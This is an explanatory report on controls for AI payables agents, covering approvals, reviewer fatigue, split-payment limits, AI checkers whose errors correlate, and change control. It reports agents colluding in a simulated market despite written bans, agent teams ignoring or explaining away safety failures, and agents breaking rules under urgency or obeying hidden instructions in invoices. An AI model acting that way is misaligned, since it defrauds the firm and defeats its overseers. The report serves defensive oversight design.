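eligible approvers = authorized approvers − the requester − the agents' controlling persons − anyone who reports to either

At the example firm, this rules out the payables manager and the rest of the payables team. If the treasurer controls the payment agent, the treasurer is ruled out too, because the same person should not control both approval and release. That leaves people such as the head of the department that ordered the goods. The department head knows whether the firm needed them but could be colluding with the supplier, so a large payment should need a second approver from outside that department. In a very small firm, the owner may be the only eligible person.

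The software should apply this rule to each payment using the personnel department's list of who reports to whom, because a manager who can pick the approver from a menu will pick the person most likely to approve.

The approval also has to come from the person, not from an agent using the person's login. Requiring a physical security key, or a prompt on a phone that no agent can operate, makes this more likely. If a second AI agent approves the payment instead, it may make the same errors as the first.

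### What the approver sees

An agent that has prepared a payment can also write a clear summary of why the firm should make it. The summary will be just as clear when the payment is fraudulent because a manager has changed the agent's instructions or given it a forged delivery note.

People are poor at spotting an agent's errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers took similar shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what it had described in its plan. In accounts payable, the equivalent is approving an invoice because the agent noted that it was matched.

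The approval screen should therefore take its facts directly from records that neither the agent nor the manager can write.

| Question for the approver | Evidence from outside the agent |
|---|---|
| Did the firm order this? | The order in the purchasing system, with the name of the person who placed it |
| Did it arrive? | The warehouse's own scan or signature |
| Where will the money go? | The full account number, the account holder's name from the bank, and the date that anyone last changed either |
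| Has the firm already paid? | The payment history from the bank |
| How much will leave the account? | The total that the bank will send, beside the amount on the order |

The last row would have helped at Citibank, where the reviewers looked at the settings but not at their effect. The agent's summary can still appear, but below the evidence and labeled as the agent's. If there are two approvers, one can confirm that the goods arrived and the other can confirm the account and the amount, so that a single misunderstanding is less likely to mislead both.

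This evidence isn't always available. A warehouse can confirm that 40 chairs arrived, but it can't confirm that a law firm provided a month of advice. For services, the approver may have to ask the person who received them, using contact details from the staff directory rather than the invoice.

### One approval for one payment

An approval should cover one exact transaction. Suppose the treasurer's deputy approves "$5,000 to Northern Paper", and the manager then changes the bank account on Northern Paper's record. If the approval identifies the supplier only by name, the payment goes to the new account with a genuine approval attached.

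To prevent this, the software can calculate a fingerprint from the details the approver saw, including the invoice number, account number, amount, currency and supporting documents. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The payment system recalculates it just before sending the money and blocks the payment if the codes differ. Jing uses this kind of approval, tied to the exact content and valid only once.

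Each approval should work only once, because a legitimate approval of $5,000 could otherwise release $5,000 twice. For the same reason, if the bank's website stops responding during a payment, the agent should find out whether the money left the account before anyone issues a new approval.

Approving in batches weakens the approval requirement. An approver who accepts "190 invoices, $950,000 in total" has not looked at any of them. A standing approval for everything from one supplier is a permission, and the firm should limit it as it would any other permission.

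Sometimes an approver wants to correct a payment instead of rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product that lets a user confirm an agent's proposed action or take control and change its details. In payables, an approver who changes the amount or the account has become a maker, so somebody else should approve the new version.

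### How well people review an agent's work

Even when the approver is independent and has good evidence, the control depends on how carefully they review it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

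Yan compared three ways of controlling the agent. One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

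| Method of control | Average number of requests | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

People who saw every action still approved two-fifths of the excessive ones. They spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. The whole session took about 11 minutes, so long hours can't explain the result.

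The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then usually approved when asked. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without anyone having to notice them. For a payables department, this suggests turning as many "ask" rules as possible into firm ones, such as never paying an account that the bank can't match to the supplier's name.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, and its members saw an excessive action only if their own rule was "ask". After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group did reliably worse than the group that approved everything, but not reliably worse than the group with the model. The money was imaginary, and approving a helpful extra such as calling the airport, as 88% of the first group did, is much less serious than approving a false invoice. A trained accountant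 with the right evidence should do better. But participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an approver's confidence doesn't show that the approvals are working.

Workload probably makes reviews worse. Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watched agents depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue, in which users get used to requests and stop reading them, as a core vulnerability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work, and that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

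Having people review individual actions still seems workable for payments. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the excessive actions when they saw every one. A firm can also delay a payment until somebody has read the file, though the number of files limits this. Some practitioners would end such reviews. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article about the defence industry, argues that humans can only rubber-stamp work done at machine speed and should audit the rules instead.

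### How many invoices one person can review

The example firm's 4,000 monthly invoices come to about 190 a day over 21 working days. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 9.5 hours a day, which is more than one person can do. At $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. That is twice the $60,000 a year the firm would lose to one false invoice a month, although the reviews would also catch honest mistakes.

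An approver with 190 invoices and other work to do will go faster. At the eight seconds per decision in Yan's experiment, the day's invoices take 25 minutes. A firm can detect this by logging how long each approval takes.

Reviewing only the largest 8% of invoices means checking about 15 a day, which takes 46 minutes. If those invoices average $30,000, they account for nearly half of the $20 million the firm pays each month. But the reviewer would never see a false invoice for $5,000.

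Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens when a reviewer gets tired. In the simulation, the reviewer catches everything up to a certain number of reviews, C, and then gets steadily worse. The probability of catching a harmful action at review number ℓ is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 50th review, 80% at the 60th and 20% from the 90th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions by coding agents. 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to look at all 125, but 22% did when software referred only the riskiest 72%. The rate fell even though some dangerous actions then never reached the reviewer.

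This result follows from a curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to data on real people. Turan also excludes fields such as banking fraud, where the truth eventually comes out and a firm can measure whether people or software predict it better. A payables department could make that comparison with old cases, but an approver still has to decide a new case before the truth is known.

Applied to the example firm, the same curve gives a useful comparison:

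| Who reviews the 190 daily invoices | Reviews per person | Share of false invoices caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 190 | 49% |
| Two people | 95 | 79% |
| Four people | 47 or 48 | 100% |

Every row totals 9.5 hours of work, so sharing the reviews among more people improves the result without adding review time. The percentages are too high because real reviewers miss things even when fresh, but the advantage of sharing probably holds.

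The table also shows when selective review is worthwhile. A tired reviewer who checks every invoice catches 49% of the false ones. A fresh reviewer who checks 15 a day does better only if those 15 include more than 49% of the false invoices. Choosing 15 at random would include 8% of them.

The firm therefore has to select payments by how a fraud would work as well as by size. A thief needs an account to receive the money, so the first payment to any new or changed account deserves a review. A random sample of the rest means that no invoice is certain to escape. Assuming 60 first payments a month, none of them above $10,000, and that the largest 8% are the invoices of $10,000 or more, the workload looks like this:

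| Payments to review | Invoices a month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | 320 | 16 |
| First payment to a new or changed account | 60 | 3 |
| Random 5% of the rest | 181 | 9 |
| Total | 561 | 28 |

This comes to about 27 reviews a day, which take 80 minutes and cost $1,400 a month. A person would always review an invented supplier's first invoice. If the thief instead uses an established supplier and sends one small false invoice a month, the random sample has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of including at least one within a year. If reviewers recognize only 60% of the false invoices they see, the chance of catching the scheme in a year falls to 31%.

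According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. But the payables agent shouldn't decide which payments are uncertain, because the manager may be able to change how readily it expresses doubt. Rules in the payment system should select the payments that need approval, and nobody in payables should know in advance which invoices the random sample will include. Changes to the agent's settings also need approval.

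### Split payments

A thief who knows the approval threshold can keep each payment below it. Suppose the example firm requires approval for any payment of $10,000 or more, and the manager wants to pay $90,000 to a false supplier. The manager has the agent produce and enter ten plausible invoices for $9,000 each, which is as easy for the agent as producing one. All ten are below the threshold, so unless another rule applies, the firm pays the whole $90,000 without a review.

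A cumulative limit for each supplier closes most of this gap. The payment system adds each new payment to everything the supplier has received in the past 30 days, and requires approval if:

new payment + payments to the same supplier in the past 30 days ≥ $10,000

The system allows the first $9,000 payment. The second would bring the total to $18,000, so the system holds it and the remaining eight for approval. This reduces the most that can be paid without approval from $90,000 to $9,000.

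The total has to include pending payments, or the system could compare each of ten simultaneous invoices with a history of zero and pass them all. A rolling 30 days is better than a calendar month, which would let one $9,000 payment through on January 31 and another on February 1. The firm should also group suppliers that share a bank account, an address or an owner, because a thief could otherwise spread the ten invoices among ten invented companies. A separate limit on the total paid to all new suppliers gives some protection if the thief uses ten unrelated accounts.

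A thief could still take $9,000 every month, or $108,000 a year. Adding a yearly limit of $50,000 per supplier would send the sixth payment to an approver, after the thief had taken $45,000.

These limits also trigger approvals for honest suppliers. A cleaning company that bills $3,000 a week would exceed $10,000 in its fourth week and need approval almost every week after that. The firm can give such a supplier a higher limit based on its contract, but someone outside payables should set it. Otherwise the manager could raise the limit for the false supplier.

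### Silence and emergencies

Approvers go on holiday, fall ill and ignore messages, so the firm has to decide what happens to a payment when nobody answers. The safe rule is to reject it. In Jing's design, a request left unanswered for a fixed time counts as rejected, and the record doesn't attribute the decision to anyone.

If an approver doesn't answer, the software should pass the request to a second eligible approver after, say, one working day, and keep holding the payment until one of them decides. If a supplier charges 1.5% a month for late payment, a day's delay on a $5,000 invoice costs $2.50. That is more than the average loss of $1.25 from paying without a review if 1 invoice in 4,000 is false. But this average understates the risk of paying unanswered invoices, because the manager can choose when to submit a false one. If the firm paid whenever the approver failed to answer, the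 manager would wait until the approver was on a plane, and unanswered invoices would be much more likely to be false than ordinary ones.

A real emergency can arise while both approvers are away, such as an electricity company threatening to cut off a factory that afternoon. But urgency is also a common excuse for skipping a control, and in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, an urgent request was often enough to make agents break a rule. An emergency procedure should therefore let someone else approve the request, but still require approval.

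The example firm could name two senior people outside payables, either of whom can approve an urgent payment by phone. The payment system would accept these approvals only for an existing supplier whose bank account has not changed in the past 90 days, and only up to $20,000 a day across all suppliers. Each approval would expire that evening. On the next working day, somebody who took no part would compare the payment with the supplier's bill. If that review always happens on time, the firm can lose at most $20,000 to a false emergency before the review.

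Neither the agent nor the payables manager should be able to switch on the emergency procedure alone. But any employee who sees something odd should be able to hold a payment without anyone's approval, because a mistaken hold usually costs a late fee, while a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Only an eligible approver should be able to release a held payment.

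## Using one AI agent to check another

Under the review plan, human approvers look at 561 of the example firm's 4,000 monthly invoices, and the firm pays the other 3,439 without anyone reading them. An AI checker (an agent whose only job is to examine another agent's work) could review all 4,000.

### The case for an AI checker

The main attraction of an AI checker is its low cost. Suppose that each check costs 10 cents, and that the checker catches 95% of false invoices but also flags 2% of honest ones. Checking 4,000 invoices a month costs $400, and a person spends about four hours, or $200, reviewing the 80 mistaken flags. The total is $600 a month, compared with $10,000 for having people review every invoice. If someone submits one false $5,000 invoice a month, the checker stops about $57,000 of the $60,000 in false invoices each year, at a cost of $7,200 including the human review.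 The checker also doesn't become less accurate over the day, as a tired human reviewer does.

COSO's list of ways to test AI output includes "multi-model validation", which means comparing the answers of independent AI models, or comparing a model's answer with that of a fixed algorithm. The other methods are human review, performance tests, continuous data analysis and validation by an outside party. A firm chooses among all of these according to the risk.

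How much a second model adds depends on how independent it really is.

### How two agents can fail together

Suppose the example firm's checker is a copy of its payables agent. If the payables agent misreads a smudged total, the copy will probably misread it too. If both agents are told to trust a supplier, neither will flag that supplier's bills. And if the payables manager controls both agents, the manager can change both at the same time.

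Agents can also rely on one another's approvals without checking the underlying evidence. Suppose an invoice agent records that a bill matches a delivery note. An approval agent reads that entry and approves the bill, and a checking agent sees the approval and adds its own. The file now has three favourable entries, but only the invoice agent looked at the delivery note. KPMG warns that an agent may rationalize another agent's wrong output to finish its own task, or rely on it because validating other agents' work is outside that task.

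### Calculating the chance that both miss

Let p be the probability that a checker misses a false invoice. If two checkers have the same p and their misses are unrelated, both miss with probability p². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two misses. Each miss either happens or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p), and multiplying that by the correlation r gives the covariance. The checkers fail independently when r = 0. If r rises to 1, they always fail together, so the second checker catches nothing the first one misses.

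With p = 0.05, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

At r = 0.6, a false invoice gets past both checkers about twelve times as often as it would if they were independent.

For the example firm, a single checker that misses 5% lets through $3,000 of the $60,000 a year. A second checker reduces this to $150 at r = 0, but only to $1,860 at r = 0.6, saving between $1,140 and $2,850 a year. If the second checker costs another $7,200, it isn't worth buying to stop this fraud alone, even if its misses are independent of the first checker's. It would make more sense where single payments are much larger.

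The formula gives an average over many false invoices, but a dishonest manager who finds a type that both checkers accept can keep submitting it.

### Evidence that models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had guessed at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random guessing.

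Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, using a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

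The 60% figure can't be used as r in the formula because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. A firm needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same invoice. Two studies from 2026 measured this more directly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of models:

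effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine models at r = 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

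Many of these items were hard enough that people disagreed about them, and some of the models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two AI-written answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The formula above gives a similar multiple, about 7.4, for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time.

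Choosing another company's model made almost no difference to the correlation. Across six leading models, it averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download.

That makes a small open model look like the ideal checker, but it also makes far more mistakes. For checkers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

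P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and the open models 34%. Two leading models from different companies would therefore both be wrong about 5.3% of the time, and a leading model paired with an open one about 4.8%. The open model's greater independence barely outweighs its lower accuracy, and a weak checker would probably delay many more legitimate invoices.

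Neither study used invoices, so the example firm would have to measure r itself by giving both checkers the same known false invoices. Even a measured average correlation can hide a serious weakness. Hossain and colleagues changed some of the reference answers so that the errors were concentrated where one group of judges already tended to agree. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which looks like greater independence, but their majority decisions became less reliable. A fraud that exploits a weakness both checkers share could have a similar effect.

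Some systems run an extra check only when models disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes one that uses a rule-based verifier when five models split three to two. This is sensible for close calls, but shared errors often produce no disagreement. In Kohli's test, the nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them.

### Whether models favour their own work

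A checker might also be lenient towards text written by its own model. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. A judge that shares another model's wrong belief will mark the wrong answer as correct, even without favouritism.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that all of them favoured their own output to some degree. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers on self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judges' uncertainty. A judge's verdicts on hard questions are close to guesses, and the earlier tests had counted some of those guesses as bias. When the paper corrected for this, half of the results that had shown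 self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

Putting a model's name on a piece of work seems to have little effect on how that model scores it. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models scored cybersecurity plans with and without their own names attached. Over 108 comparisons, the average change in score was zero.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models favor model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that carries over to accounts payable, a fluent AI-written justification for a false invoice could sway a checking model from any developer. Shared errors are a better-supported reason than self-preference for using a different model as the checker.

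### What independence requires

An AI checker needs to be separate from the agent it checks in four respects.

| What to separate | What the firm does | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Uses a model whose errors differ in tests | Both agents misread the same document |
| Context | Starts the checker afresh, with its own instructions and without the first agent's conclusions | The checker accepts the first agent's reasoning |
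| Evidence | Gives the checker records from a source that the first agent and the manager can't edit | One forged document deceives both |
| Owner | Puts someone outside payables in charge of the checker | The manager changes both agents |

Two vendors may sell products with different names that run on the same model. KPMG advises firms to ask whether their agents use different models, and whether an agent that directs the others is allowed to choose the model for each task. An agent with that permission could assign the same model to do the work and to check it.

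The firm can keep the checker's context separate by having it work out whom to pay and how much from the original documents, before it sees the first agent's answer. Ordinary software then compares the two answers. This prevents the checker from simply agreeing with the first agent, though it costs more than asking the checker to review a finished file.

Separate evidence matters because false records can raise p far above 5%. In the support-ticket experiment by Sadon and colleagues, current models relied on false chat messages in 47 of 57 runs (82%). Even if two checkers' errors were unrelated, both would accept such a message about 68% of the time ((47/57)² ≈ 0.68). Giving one of them the warehouse's own delivery scan would help more than changing its model.

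The effect of a shared owner can be estimated too. Let c be the probability that the manager disables both checkers, for example by telling them to trust a false supplier. Then:

P(both miss) = c + (1 − c) × (p² + r × p × (1 − p))

If c is 10%, p is 5% and r is 0.6, a false invoice gets past both checkers 12.8% of the time. Replacing one model so that r falls to zero reduces this only to 10.2%. Keeping the same two models but moving one checker out of the manager's control, so that c falls to zero, reduces it to 3.1%. The 10% is an assumption, but moving a checker helps more than replacing a model whenever c is above about 3%.

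The head of financial control could own the checker at the example firm, provided they don't report to the payables manager. Internal audit would be less suitable because it may later have to judge whether the checker works.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Adding agents can weaken a control even if every agent is honest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Each team had a project manager agent and eight programming agents. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

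The researchers tested five Anthropic models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is.

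Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they saw that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task, so other causes must also matter.

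Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead worked better, especially when combined with a written safety specification. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points of each task's safety score.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
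|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

In a third task, writing consulting proposals, the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams that had this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

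All of these teams used Anthropic models, and nobody in the experiments was trying to steal. Still, the results suggest a weakness in dividing payables among four agents. The invoice agent can enter a bill correctly, and the approval agent can match it correctly to an order, without either checking why a new supplier with no website is charging $9,000 for advice. The firm should make one checker responsible for the whole transaction, from the supplier's first appearance to the payment.

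That checker can't have all the powers of the safety lead in the experiment, who could modify any file. In payables, an agent that could correct the supplier record, the invoice and the payment would hold conflicting duties again. The checker should be able to stop a payment and explain why, but leave the correction to whoever normally does that step.

### Written rules and enforced rules

A firm might try to prevent collusion among its agents by forbidding it in their prompts. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such a ban in a simulated market. Two AI agents ran competing companies that sold the same two products. In each round they chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. The companies could collude without communicating if each specialized in a different product.

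The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. They classed collusion as severe when specialization or market concentration far exceeded what ordinary competition between the two companies would produce.

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts | 44.4% |
| Rules enforced by outside software | 5.6% |

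The written ban made no reliable difference, and with GPT-5 Mini running both companies, average collusion was higher under the ban than without it. In the enforced condition, a program checked the companies' output and market shares for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds and no language model. Violations led first to a warning, then to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and eventually to suspension from the market. The agents also received a notice of their status every round, so part of the improvement may have come from repeated reminders.

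Using different models did not prevent collusion. Pairs of models from different companies, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The experiment's main weakness is that the enforcement program and the researchers' score both relied on specialization and concentration, so agents that learned to avoid fines would score well even if they had found another way to collude. The researchers acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

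Market collusion also differs from fraud inside a firm. The simulated agents were rivals with a profit motive, and each gained by cooperating with the other. The payables agents work for one firm, earn nothing from a false invoice and may just be obeying the manager. The market data were public, while a fraudulent manager hides the evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often payables agents would collude, or that fining them would help. It does give some reason to doubt that an agent will follow an instruction in its prompt when the instruction conflicts with its goals, which is consistent with the results of the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues.

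The researchers' condition for deterrence applies more naturally to the manager than to the agents. Cheating doesn't pay if:

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

If a scheme brings in $60,000 a year and the firm has a 31% chance of detecting it within the year, the penalty has to cost the manager at least $194,000 to deter the scheme. For the agents, the practical equivalent of a fine is a payment system that rejects the transaction.

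### Choosing between an AI checker and a fixed rule

A fixed rule is a test that ordinary software applies the same way every time, such as blocking a payment if the account number differs from the one on file. COSO advises that, before using generative AI, firms consider whether a simpler technology would be more reliable.

| Question | Suitable checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the account number match the one on file? | Fixed rule | The comparison is exact |
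| Has the supplier passed its 30-day limit? | Fixed rule | The answer is simple arithmetic |
| Does the contract cover the work on the invoice? | AI checker | The wording varies too much for a rule |
| Does a scanned delivery note look altered? | AI checker, then a person | Forgeries take many forms, and a flag may be wrong |
| Did the consultant give the advice? | The person who received it | The documents alone can't settle it |

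An AI checker has to read text that a thief may have written, and that text can include hidden instructions to approve the invoice. Such instructions don't affect fixed rules, but rules cover only what their author thought of. They will pass a false invoice that has a valid order number, a consistent account and an amount below every limit, even if the description makes no sense.

Rules and models work well together because they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI checker misses 5% of false invoices and a set of rules misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, 2.5% of false invoices get past both. With two AI checkers that each miss 5%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.6, 3.1% get past both. A mediocre set of rules can therefore add more protection than a second, much more accurate model, and it costs almost nothing to run.

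The firm can also limit the harm from an AI checker's mistakes by letting it hold payments but never release them. Every payment still has to pass the fixed rules and any human approval it would otherwise need. A mistaken hold then takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, and a missed fraud leaves the firm no worse off than it was without the checker, as long as managers don't cut the human reviews because they trust it. COSO says that monitoring systems need monitoring too, and recommends regular recalibration and comparing past decisions with what happened. If the checker's flags fall from 80 a month to 10, its owner should find out whether the invoices have improved or somebody has changed the checker.

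## Controlling who can change the agent

The example firm's approvals, supplier limits and AI checker all depend on settings, such as the amount above which a person must approve a payment. An employee who can edit those settings can get the agent to pay a false invoice as part of its normal work, without asking it to do anything wrong.

### What an employee can change

An employee can edit an agent's prompt, thresholds, tools, data sources or model version, and the model's provider can update the model. Any of these changes can weaken a control and still have an innocent explanation.

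| What changes | Innocent explanation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Northern Paper's delivery notes arrive late, so the agent shouldn't wait for them | The firm pays for paper that never came |
| Threshold | The approvers have too much work | Larger invoices go out without human approval |
| Tools | The invoice agent needs to correct typing errors in supplier records | The agent can redirect a genuine payment |
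| Data source | A shared spreadsheet is easier to read than the warehouse system | Anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can invent a delivery |
| Model version | The new model costs less | The agent accepts forgeries that the old model caught |
| Provider's update | The provider has improved the model | The same, without any decision by the firm |

A new tool can also bring back a conflict that the firm had removed. If a tool lets the invoice agent edit supplier records, the agent then holds two duties that the firm's policy keeps apart. The firm should therefore repeat its conflict check whenever an agent gains a tool.

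COSO advises firms to keep an AI "bill of materials" for important uses, with logs of the prompts, outputs, model version, parameters and plugins. An investigator could then work out which instructions the agent had when it paid a particular invoice.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

xAI has twice blamed a lone employee for changing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, Grok began ignoring sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder said that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users could read Grok's prompt, and several found the new line.

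In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m., and that xAI gave an explanation nearly two days later. In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add checks to stop employees from editing them without review.

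xAI had a review process, but its software evidently let an employee skip it. The public noticed both changes quickly because one was visible in the prompt and the other produced absurd answers. A dishonest change to a payables agent might affect one invoice in 4,000, and that invoice may be seen only by the manager and the bank that receives the stolen money. The firm therefore has to control changes to the agent rather than wait for it to behave oddly.

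### Separating configuration from review

COSO calls for separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. Someone with both powers could loosen a setting and then approve whatever output the looser setting allows.

COSO illustrates the rule with an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. More than one party must approve any change to the threshold, and the change must be logged. Afterwards, staff check a sample of entries for accuracy and monitor the model for changes in behaviour.

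In that example, the danger is in lowering the threshold, since the agent then posts less certain matches, while for a payment limit the danger is in raising it. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting.

*Control 2.8*, part of a 2026 framework for financial firms, requires four different people to create, review, approve and deploy each version of an agent used across the enterprise. An agent that serves one team needs only a creator and a separate approver, and a personal agent requires no separation of duties. A payables agent serves one team but can send the firm's money to strangers, so it seems to belong in the strictest group.

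The example firm could divide a configuration change like this:

- The payables manager proposes the change and explains the reason.
- An accountant outside payables reads it and tests it on old invoices.
- The head of financial control approves the exact version that the accountant tested.
- An IT release manager installs it, and the software rejects any version that differs from the approved one.

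The manager can still be the agent's named owner. COSO says owners should have the authority to make necessary changes, but that authority can consist of the right to propose changes and the duty to answer for the results.

*Control 2.8* also warns that checks on group membership can miss the logins that software uses. Firms often assign permissions to groups of staff, and these logins may not belong to any group. Suppose the example firm bars everyone in the payables group from installing a new configuration. The agent's login isn't in that group, so the manager could still ask the agent to install the change. The firm has to review the agent's permissions separately and make sure the agent can't edit its own settings.

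### Raising the payment threshold alone

At the example firm, a person approves every invoice of $10,000 or more. There are 320 of these a month, worth $9.6 million in total. Assume 280 of them are below $50,000 and average $20,000, and the other 40 average $100,000. The manager raises the threshold to $50,000 without asking anyone.

| | Threshold of $10,000 | Threshold of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
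| Invoices a person reviews because of their size | 320 a month | 40 a month |
| Value of those invoices | $9.6 million | $4 million |
| All human reviews, including first payments and the random sample | 561 a month | 295 a month |
| Time spent on reviews | 28 hours a month | 15 hours a month |
| Chance that a person sees a false $45,000 invoice from an established supplier | 100% | 5% |

One edit removes guaranteed human review from $5.6 million of payments a month. If reviewers recognize 60% of the false invoices they see, the chance of stopping the $45,000 invoice falls from 60% to 3%. The 30-day limit for each supplier won't help if the software reads that limit from the same setting. A cap that the bank enforces might help, because the manager can't change it.

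The edit also saves about 13 hours of review a month, worth roughly $665, so the manager has a respectable reason for it. Whoever approves the change should therefore see the whole table, not just the new number. At Citibank, three people reviewed a payment's settings and none realized how much money would leave the bank.

The manager could also raise the threshold on Tuesday, pay the false invoice and restore the old figure on Wednesday. An auditor who checks the setting at the end of the month would find $10,000, as expected. A version history reveals the edit if the manager can't alter it and somebody else reads it.

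Small increases are harder to notice than large ones. If a manager raises a $10,000 threshold by 10% every month, it passes $31,000 after a year, although no single request looks large. Approvers should compare each request with the last threshold that the firm fully tested, as well as with the previous month's.

### Testing changes and undoing them

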